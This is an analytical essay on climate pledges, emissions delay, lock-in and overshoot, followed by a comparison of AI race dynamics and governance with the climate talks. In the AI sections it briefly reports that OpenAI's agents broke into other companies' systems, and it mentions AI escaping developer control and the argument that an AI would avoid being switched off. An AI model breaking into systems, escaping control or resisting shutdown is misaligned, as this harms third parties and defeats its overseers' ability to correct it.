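Projected warming under countries' pledges rose by about 0.1°C between 2025 and 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) quotes UNEP's two reasons for the rise, the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions. UNEP counted the American pledge in 2025 because the withdrawal did not take effect until January 2026. It then replaced the pledge with a projection of U.S. emissions under current policies. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), removing the American pledge and net-zero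 target adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming.

Much of the deterioration is therefore a correction, because UNEP's 2025 figure included a pledge that the Trump administration had already disowned. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) warned that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of that year's improvement. The projection for current policies had never included the pledge, so it did not change. But American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered. Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks the full effect of the withdrawal is probably larger than UNEP's 0.1°C because other governments will also weaken their efforts.

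Even if countries fulfil all their pledges, including those that depend on foreign help, their emissions in 2035 will be 16 GtCO2e above the level needed for 1.5°C, according to the 2026 report. Measured against the previous year's benchmark, the gap would have been 25 GtCO2e. Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is not progress. UNEP had to adopt an easier benchmark, one that allows more warming along the way, because countries had missed the old one.

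### How much of the improvement came from Paris?

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for around 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. The projection for current policies is now 2.8°C, about 1.2°C lower. The 2.1°C projection includes promises that governments have not yet turned into policies, so using it would overstate what the agreement has achieved. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's claim that the agreement played a key role in lowering the projections, but its effect is hard to separate from two other effects.

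Cheaper technology probably accounts for some of the progress since Paris. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than projected in UNEP's 2015 scenarios, and renewable capacity as a whole three times faster. India reached its 2030 target for non-fossil generating capacity in 2021. The pledge may have encouraged investors, but reaching the target nine years early suggests that falling prices probably mattered more. Prices had already fallen a long way before Paris, partly because of national subsidies unrelated to the agreement.

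Forecasters also changed their methods and data. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, and 0.1°C of that came from methodological updates. Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies rose from 2.6 to 2.7°C, mostly for similar reasons. Older forecasts also tended to assume that coal use would keep growing quickly, although China's coal use had already dipped in 2014.

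Climate policies reduce emissions. UNEP examined more than 220 evaluations and found that policies for the electricity sector cut emissions by an average of 9% compared with having no such policies. Carbon taxes and permit markets cut emissions by 5 to 13%. But governments adopted some of these policies before the Paris Agreement, and might have adopted others without it.

Nearly all of the improvement also depends on future emissions. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes 0.45°C of warming, so a fall of 1.2°C means emitting roughly 2,700 billion tonnes less over the century. If emissions had kept growing by 1.7% a year after 2015, countries would have emitted only about 30 billion tonnes more by 2025 than they did. The other 99% of the saving is future emissions that forecasters no longer expect.

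The agreement's clearest contribution may be the net-zero targets. In Paris, governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming, and many of them adopted net-zero targets after it appeared in 2018. These targets lower UNEP's projected warming from 2.6 to 2.1°C, but this half degree is the part of the projected reduction with the fewest policies behind it. Progress has been slow since. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) notes that five years earlier UNEP already thought net-zero pledges could limit warming to 2.2°C.

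The Paris Agreement probably lowered expected warming somewhat by giving governments a reason to set targets and revisit them. Cheaper technology seems likely to have lowered it more.

### How delay makes the cuts steeper

Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 and currently emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall by the same percentage every year, the total over all future years is the first year's emissions divided by that percentage. A cut of 4% a year uses up exactly the 1,000 billion tonnes, because 40 divided by 0.04 is 1,000. If countries wait at their current level first, they have to fit the same decline into a smaller budget:

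| Years of waiting | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Yearly cut needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 5 | 800 | 5% |
| 10 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 15 | 400 | 10% |
| 20 | 200 | 20% |

The first five years of delay raise the required yearly cut in emissions by one percentage point, and the last five raise it by ten. After 25 years of delay, emissions have used up the carbon budget.

The real figures follow the same pattern. According to UNEP, the lowest-overshoot path still open requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, which is 5.8% a year, or 5.7% by UNEP's own calculation. If countries fulfil their pledges, emissions will fall by only 11 to 15%, or 1.2 to 1.6% a year. UNEP's path starts slowly, with a cut of 18% by 2030, or about 3.9% a year. Countries would then have to cut emissions by 7.7% a year until 2035. Any government that falls behind in the first five years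 will have to make even faster cuts in the next five.

UNEP made a similar calculation in 2019. It estimated that countries aiming for 1.5°C would have needed to cut emissions by 3.3% a year starting in 2010, but by 7.6% a year starting in 2020. The newer figure of 5.7% is lower only because the 2019 target was stricter. Cuts of 7.6% a year would have reduced emissions by about 55% by 2030, while the current path requires a smaller reduction five years later, with warming reaching 1.7 to 1.8°C along the way.

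Five more years at current emissions would add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press that an extra tenth of a degree would expose another 140 million people to dangerous heat. The climate scientist Michael Mann put the economic loss at about $1.2 trillion. These were quick estimates for a news story, but they give a rough idea of the harm from five years of delay.

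The IPCC estimates that people emitted about 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 1990 and 2019, enough for about 0.45°C of warming. Governments could not have prevented all of that warming, since no economy could have stopped burning fossil fuels in 1990. But if emissions had been a fifth lower over those 30 years, the world would have avoided about 0.09°C. That is roughly a third to a half of the 0.2 to 0.3°C by which the best remaining path overshoots the 1.5°C limit.

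### Carbon lock-in

Waiting also makes emissions harder to cut, because companies go on building things that burn fossil fuels. The simple budget calculation leaves this out. A coal-fired power station typically runs for about 40 years. Energy researchers use the term carbon lock-in for the way such long-lived equipment, and the people who depend on it, commit a country to future emissions.

Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $65 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 pays for building the plant and $35 for fuel and staff, and solar power costs $50. Before anyone builds the coal plant, solar is $15 cheaper and needs no help from climate policy. Once the plant exists, its owner has spent the $30 whether or not it runs, so running it costs only $35, which is $15 less than solar. A coal plant emits about a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so the government would now need a carbon price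 of more than $15 a tonne to close it.

In 2022 the IPCC estimated that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of CO2 if people used it as they had in the past, and that planned infrastructure would raise this to about 850 billion. Emissions from the existing infrastructure alone would be more than four times the carbon budget that remained for 1.5°C in late 2026, and would add about 0.3°C of warming.

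A working plant also has owners, lenders and employees who lose if it closes early, and often a town that relies on its taxes. Aklin and Mildenberger think these groups determine climate policy. Each new plant adds to them. Germany agreed to pay two companies up to €4.35 billion to close their lignite (brown coal) power stations early. Old plants can also return to heavier use, as American coal plants did in 2025.

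Lock-in makes changing course more expensive, but not impossible. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Clean equipment can produce lock-in too, since a solar farm costs very little to run once built. But Climate Action Tracker reports that companies are still building fossil-fuel infrastructure and that this, along with growing energy demand, is pushing emissions up.

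### What overshoot and return can undo

UNEP no longer thinks countries can keep warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* quotes UNEP's director, Inger Andersen: "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed". The remaining option is overshoot, in which warming exceeds the limit for some decades before people bring it back down.

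In UNEP's best case, countries reach net-zero CO2 emissions around 2050. Warming has a 66% chance of peaking at no more than 1.7 to 1.8°C, and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. To bring warming back down, people would have to remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air and store it permanently, about eight years' worth of current emissions. At $100 a tonne, far below the current cost of using machines to filter CO2 from the air, that would come to $32 trillion. Planting trees is cheaper, but forests need land and can burn.

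By the IPCC's rule, removing 320 billion tonnes would lower the temperature by only about 0.14°C, less than the 0.2 to 0.3°C that returning to 1.5°C seems to require. The gap exists partly because UNEP uses stricter odds for the peak than for the return, so the middle estimate of the peak is lower than 1.7 to 1.8°C. Falling methane emissions would probably also provide some of the cooling, because methane breaks down in the air within about a decade.

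Companies have hardly begun to remove CO2 on this scale, and Eos notes that a return to 1.5°C within this century becomes increasingly difficult if warming passes 1.8°C. The Stanford climate scientist Rob Jackson told Borenstein, of the Associated Press, that the plan was the best hope but "absolutely not" likely. Governments have not promised anything like it. Climate Action Tracker expects 1.9°C of warming in 2100, with no return to 1.5°C, even if governments meet every pledge and net-zero target.

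If the temperature did come back down, some of the damage would be undone. Heatwaves and extreme rainfall depend mainly on how warm the world is at the time, so they should become less frequent again. Arctic summer sea ice would probably recover too.

Other losses, such as extinctions, would outlast the overshoot. Dawn reports that 1.5°C of warming would destroy at least 70% of coral reefs and 2°C would destroy 99%. Reefs that have lost most of their corals may take many decades to regrow, if they do at all. Thawing permafrost also releases carbon, which people would have to remove in addition to their own emissions.

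The sea would also keep rising for centuries, because the deep ocean warms slowly and large ice sheets regrow very slowly. Health Policy Watch cites a projection that the 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise expected by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. Salt water is already contaminating drinking water on low-lying islands, and people who have to leave these islands in the next few decades would gain little from a cooler world in 2100.

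For the ice sheets, the length of the overshoot matters as well as its height. A long period above a threshold may start an irreversible collapse even if a brief one might not. Scientists do not know exactly where these thresholds lie, so governments that plan to overshoot and return cannot be sure which losses they are accepting.

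## Whether AI poses the same incentive problem

Governments that put off cutting emissions now face steeper cuts and some losses they cannot undo. They delayed partly because each country paid for its own cuts while most of the benefit went to other countries. They would have the same reason to delay acting on AI only if the costs and benefits of building it, or of holding back, were divided between countries in a similar way.

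### What people conclude from the climate talks

Perlo wants governments to start drafting an AI agreement early, and he also sees Kyoto as a warning. Negotiators there were too optimistic that American politicians would ratify a treaty that didn't limit China's emissions. He expects the rivalry over AI to be harsher because it involves national security.

In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Steve Newman advises more patience. Climate campaigners spent decades building organisations, expertise and contacts with politicians, so they had well-designed policies ready when Congress wanted to subsidise clean energy in 2022. He thinks people worried about AI should build the same kind of institutions now and settle the details later. Congress voted in July 2025 to end many of those subsidies early, which weakens his example, although the campaigners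 did get the law passed.

According to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, most experts who compare the two fields recommend a body like the IPCC for AI instead of a treaty. The United States and China may be less willing to limit themselves on AI than on climate.

Leicht takes a bleaker view in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, using naval and nuclear treaties as precedents. After the First World War, the great powers kept building warships and signed a treaty only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of a bigger fleet. Writing in 2025, Leicht thought no major power had a comparable reason to limit AI in advance. He expects agreements only after something has gone wrong, and wants officials to have narrow proposals ready for that moment.

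Some writers think cooperation is easier on climate than on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked in 2024 how the climate treaties had gone and called climate "a dramatically easier problem". In *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), the blogger act65 argues that climate change begins as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes an assurance game as the damage mounts and countries deal with one another repeatedly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would not follow that path, act65 argues, because a lead in AI is not used up as a fishery is, one winner might end the contest, and rivals cannot see one another's failures.

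The claim about climate is doubtful. In Barrett's simple model, greater damage does not remove the temptation to free-ride, and countries still free-ride after 34 years of the UNFCCC. Cheap solar power seems to have changed their behaviour more than mounting damage has. The claim about AI depends on the winner being able to control what it builds, and act65 accepts that evidence against this could change the game.

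A comparison can also be useful where the two cases differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many used the nuclear case to show what would not work for AI or to get ambitious proposals considered, and neither use requires the two technologies to be much alike.

### Capability is what everyone wants

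Carbon dioxide is a by-product of the electricity, steel and transport that governments want, and most governments would gladly have these without the emissions. Companies and governments want AI capability itself, however, so a limit on it takes away benefits along with the danger.

Part of the benefit of AI comes from being ahead of rivals. A country might become weaker than its neighbour if the neighbour had much better AI, but it does not become weaker because the neighbour burns more coal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. In one example, a firm's profits grow twice as fast when its rival stands still as when the rival keeps up.

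This kind of rivalry reduces what each side loses if both slow down, and increases what one side loses if it slows down alone. If both slow down equally, neither falls behind, but a side that slows down alone loses its position as well as the immediate benefits.

A climate agreement can start with a few willing countries more easily than an AI agreement can. In Barrett's model, the coalition's three members do better than they would with no agreement, even though every other country free-rides. A few countries that held back on AI while a leading developer carried on might end up worse off than if nobody had held back.

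### Who suffers if AI goes wrong

On average, a country bears less than 10% of the harm from its own emissions. By contrast, an AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm them as much as anyone else, so even a selfish developer has a reason to be careful. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good for the people doing it.

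Many lesser harms from AI are closer to pollution. If criminals use a model to break into hospital computers, the patients suffer much more than the developer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) compares AI safety with a stable climate, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay for it, and predicts that companies and countries will therefore spend too little on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a company that gains when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay for its own.

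A company cannot lose more than it is worth, even in a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could double its value by taking a 10% risk of a disaster that would destroy it and do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. On average, the company would gain $0.8 trillion and everyone else would lose $5 trillion. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also consider only their own lost profits, and they would have more reason for restraint if they cared about the rest of the damage.

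A government has more reason to be careful than a company does, since the victims would include its own citizens. But it would still ignore most of the harm to people abroad.

### Two leading countries instead of nearly 200

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most advanced AI. This should make agreement easier. Barrett's coalition stops at three members, which is too few when nearly 200 countries need to cooperate but would include everyone if only two did. If two identical countries faced the costs and benefits of the earlier ten-country example, each would get 2 by cooperating and only 1.5 by leaving, because the other would then go back to its own lower effort.

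Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states with the means and motive to provide a public good whatever others do. The United States and China might be such a group. If they agreed, they would not need the consent of a hundred other governments, as a COP does, and each could bind its own companies through ordinary law. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) also questions why coordination should be so hard when some people in the race say AI is a huge and imminent danger.

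The same concentration leaves everyone else with little influence. Leicht thinks the United States needs almost nothing from other countries on AI, and that those countries have too little expertise or leverage to put pressure on it. By contrast, small island states have at least had a vote at the climate talks.

Grey and Segerie say AI involves more diverse actors than climate does. That is fair if the actors include everyone who adapts or uses AI, but few organisations can afford the chips and data centres behind the most advanced systems. If those systems became much cheaper to build, an agreement between two countries would no longer be enough.

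Having few participants does not guarantee restraint. The nuclear arms race had two main ones, and they built tens of thousands of warheads before agreeing to reduce them.

### Counting fuel and checking on AI

Governments can estimate most of a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the coal, oil and gas it burns. Companies keep records of fuel sales, the carbon content of each fuel is known, and a power station is hard to hide. Estimates for forests and farmland are much rougher.

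AI has no standard unit of measurement equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Newman notes that people cannot measure AI capabilities objectively, let alone the risks. As act65 points out, advanced chips are among the few inputs that outsiders could count. But a company can use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work, and an inspector would have to see some of the software, or how the company trained it, to tell which.

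Companies and governments closely guard the information that inspectors of an AI agreement would see. Leicht accepts that researchers have made verification more technically feasible, but thinks both great powers would still find the political drawbacks too great, because inspectors would learn secrets. Hatz describes a similar problem in a study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to trust each other, since each risked giving away sensitive information.

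*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines one possible solution, which is to build the checks into the chips. A chip that could prove how its owner had used it without revealing the software would reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Nobody has yet tested such a system between rival powers.

The climate talks show that measurement alone does not produce restraint. Everyone could see that Canada's emissions were far above its Kyoto limit, yet Canada left the protocol without a penalty. Verification helps most when countries would rather cooperate and mainly fear that others will cheat.

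### No equivalent of cheap solar power

Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, when Newman was writing. As the price fell, governments that cared little about the climate began to build solar farms because they were cheap. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on price in the same way. Grey and Segerie also list the availability of substitutes as one reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded.

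Some safety work does pay for itself. Training models to follow instructions, for example, made them better behaved and more useful. But because of this overlap, a country that shares a safety method may also help a rival build more capable AI. Germany's solar subsidies, by contrast, made panels cheaper for everyone, and the climate benefited wherever people installed them.

Newman sees one clear advantage for AI. Safety research and testing would cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars countries have to spend rebuilding their energy systems. This comparison holds for precautions that developers can take while they keep building, but a long pause would also mean going without whatever the AI would have provided in the meantime, such as new medicines.

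### A game in which the danger changes the answer

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates these incentives. Two states each decide whether to build transformative AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one builds, it gets 10, and its rival gets −4 because it has fallen behind. If both build, each gets 5.

Building also creates a risk of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by another 100. The probability of disaster is p if one state builds and q if both do. q is higher than p because two builders have more chances to make a mistake and less time to prevent one.

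| What the two states do | Payoff to this state | p = 1%, q = 2% | p = 10%, q = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| This state builds, its rival holds back | 10 − 100p | 9 | 0 |
| Both build | 5 − 100q | 3 | −10 |
| This state holds back, its rival builds | −4 − 100p | −5 | −14 |

When the risks are low, a state does better by building no matter what its rival does. It gets 9 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of −5 if the rival builds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states build and get 3 each when they could have had 6 each if both had held back.

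When the risks are high, a state still prefers to build if its rival does, because −10 is better than −14. But if the rival holds back, the state gets 6 by also holding back and 0 by building. The game becomes an assurance game once p exceeds 4%, because a lone builder's expected payoff then falls below 6.

Shared belief in the danger can therefore turn one kind of game into the other. This cannot happen in Barrett's simple climate model, where greater harm raises the gains from leaving the coalition and from staying in it by the same proportion. A single country's emissions add only a little to the damage it suffers, whereas a state that builds dangerous AI may cause the whole disaster it suffers. In that respect, AI is more like a climate threshold whose location everyone knows.

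States would still take risks that are bad for the world. If p is 3%, a state gains 1 by building alone, while its rival loses 13 and other countries face the danger without a say in the decision. The tipping point also depends heavily on the prize. If a lone builder could expect 60 instead of 10, it would be tempted to build as long as p was below 54%.

### What published models find

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut its precautions to get ahead.

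Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to its most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. It modelled two states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) or pause. It set the risk that a racing winner loses control of its AI at 15%, based loosely on surveys of researchers, and assumed that a state that paused would eventually build superintelligence safely.

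The result depends on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these limits, where 1 means that a disaster is exactly as bad as a safe win is good:

| Conditions | Both race if the disaster is below | Each pauses whatever its rival does if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
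| Smaller advantage for the winner | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two limits, the states are in an assurance game. If the outcome is hard to predict, racing does less to secure victory, so states have less reason to accept the risk. When one state is well ahead in the model, it can pause while the state behind races, because racing is the trailing state's only real chance of winning.

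The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions. It assumes that each side has an equal chance of winning, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that the risk of doom is the same whether one side builds or both do. If winning is worth W and doom is a loss of D, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

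These models treat the race as a single decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The firms risk disaster only when the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is in a middle range, they may race or slow down to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, always racing is no longer a stable strategy, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

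The size of the middle range depends on how fast safety research advances. Suppose the risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as the leader overtakes safety research. With the example's profit figures, if safety research advances at half the top speed of development, the firms can sustain the slower pace once the risk reaches 0.5 per unit of time. If it advances at 90% of the top speed, a risk of 0.1 is enough, because the firms have less to gain by racing ahead of it.

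*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, reaches the opposite result. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, and retaliation would do the attacker 100 units of harm. Ignoring other losses, the attacker would need a prize worth at least 100 units. If retaliation would do 200 units of harm, the prize would have to be worth at least 200, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive. In the paper's model of the AGI race, however, the harm from a disaster does not affect when a player deploys its AI, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely.

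The invented game can produce that result too. If a rival is certain to build and a second builder adds no risk, a state gets 5 − 100p from building and −4 − 100p from holding back, so building is better by 9 however likely the disaster is. The models therefore differ mainly in whether one side's restraint can make the other hold back. That is plausible if each side can see what the other is doing and respond, but much less plausible if one side has already decided what to do.

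### Leaders who doubt the danger or each other

A government acts on the risk it believes in. Suppose that one state in the invented game believes the high risks and the other believes the low ones. The less worried state will build whatever the other does. The more worried state can see this, and it expects a payoff of −14 if it holds back and −10 if it builds. It therefore builds too, so fear of the danger in only one state does not stop either from building.

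Leicht argues that governments are far from agreeing even on how important AI is. He saw surprisingly little bargaining from countries outside the top tier when the United States planned to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Hatz reports a similar argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers knew they were vulnerable. Boudreaux and his colleagues consider a broad AI agreement unlikely until the major powers agree on the benefits of restraint.

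Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising. But their evidence consists largely of open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, all of which require a government to give up much less than a pause would. A government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still care more about a lead over its rival than about avoiding that risk.

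Leaders may also weigh the outcomes differently from the models. In a comment on the philosophy teacher's essay, one reader noted that a leader might hope superintelligence would cure ageing, and so accept more risk than a cautious planner would. The reader also thought that losing to a rival might leave much of what people value intact. If losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides may even prefer a race to a joint pause when the risk of doom is very low. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly argues that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. A model that treats conquest and destruction as equally bad can therefore understate the temptation to race.

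Even two governments that agreed about the danger might not trust each other. With risks of 10% and 15%, a state in the invented game should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too. With risks of 5% and 8%, that threshold rises to about 86%. When the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint, a little suspicion can start a race that neither side wants.

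Secrecy makes that suspicion harder to overcome, because companies can use their newest AI systems internally before anyone outside knows about them. In one version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its progress for a fixed time. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain restraint only if that time is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival finds out and starts racing too.

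## Doubt and public attention in the case of AI

Coal, oil and electricity companies spent years persuading politicians that the risk from carbon dioxide was doubtful, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly described the danger of their own product. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The closest an oil company came in the 1990s was probably a 1997 speech in which John Browne, the head of BP, said it was time to consider climate policy even though nobody had yet proved the link between greenhouse gases and warming.

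### Warnings from inside the companies

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

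On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown yet, but wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if that became necessary.

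OpenAI backed the idea in a company statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company expected that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

Amodei went further on 12 September in another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps are difficult for the same reason as a climate treaty, because they depend on what rivals do.

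### What the industry paid for

Companies and investors in AI have also spent heavily on elections, mostly to keep regulation light. Much of the money went to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. These are the largest commitments that the groups themselves or the New York Times had reported by February 2026:

| Source of the money | Amount | Aim |
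|---|---|---|
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, through Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | Elect candidates who prefer one national framework to separate state laws |
| Meta, through its own super PACs | $65 million | Elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic, to a group called Public First Action | $20 million | Elect candidates who support AI safeguards |

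Leading the Future alone raised about 15 times what the Global Climate Coalition recorded spending from 1994 to 2001, before adjusting for inflation. AI companies also lobby directly. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on AI and many other subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million.

The main fight in 2025 was over state laws. Republican leaders in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and lobbyists for several of the largest technology companies supported them. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

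Leading the Future bases its case on lost innovation and competition with China, much as the Global Climate Coalition stressed costs and developing countries. Neither argument requires claiming that the product is safe. The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state law on AI safety. One advertisement attacked him for his earlier work at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration authorities use.

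A company can sincerely warn about AI and still prefer one national law to 50 state laws. As with arguments for delaying climate action, it helps to ask whether the company proposes a remedy. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported, but by then Brockman had helped fund a campaign against state rules even though no national law existed to replace them.

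The spending seems to have had little effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the well-funded pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their money into victories in November. But the Democrats won control of Congress that year for many reasons, so the results are weak evidence about what the money would achieve in a closer election. The AI industry is also more divided than the fossil-fuel companies were in the early 1990s, since Anthropic is funding the opposing side.

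### Scepticism as a political tool

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, suggested in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that companies might one day cast doubt on the dangers of AI, as tobacco and oil companies had done with their own products. He thought most scepticism about superintelligence was honest at the time, but he expected large companies to have a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation. He thought they would probably succeed, because the subject is inherently uncertain and they could promote the views of the many existing sceptics.

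Baum was right that people who profit from AI would spend heavily to prevent regulation. He did not foresee that the heads of the companies would be among the best-known people warning of the danger. The investors have acted more as he predicted. Marc Andreessen, whose firm is one of the main funders of Leading the Future, wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a "category error".

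But Andreessen may sincerely believe this. To show that someone is manufacturing doubt about AI, a critic would need evidence that the person privately thinks otherwise, as the Global Climate Coalition's 1995 primer provided in the case of climate.

AI companies could also mislead people by staying silent. Anyone could read published research to learn what Exxon knew about warming, but an AI company may be the only organisation that has tested its newest model. If the company does not publish an alarming finding, outside scientists cannot easily discover it themselves.

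### Whether talk of catastrophe is hype

Some critics think the warnings serve the industry. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who predict abundance both exaggerate what the technology can do. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, instead accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would suit it, which would make the warnings a way to burden smaller rivals.

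Both motives are plausible, and a chief executive who warns about AI while raising money to build it invites suspicion. But many people who warn about AI have little to gain from its sale. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the same methods, works at a university. Companies have also done things that cost them money. Altman said that the July break-ins forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These examples don't show that the warnings are correct, but they make it harder to dismiss them all as advertising.

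Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them, but no less concerned about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured how individuals felt, so they cannot rule out that catastrophic risks take up parliamentary time or research money that would otherwise go to present problems.

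### Experts who sincerely disagree

Another, simpler explanation for much of the doubt is that well-informed people disagree. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5%. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and people who study AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society.

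Some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The experts who worried least tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

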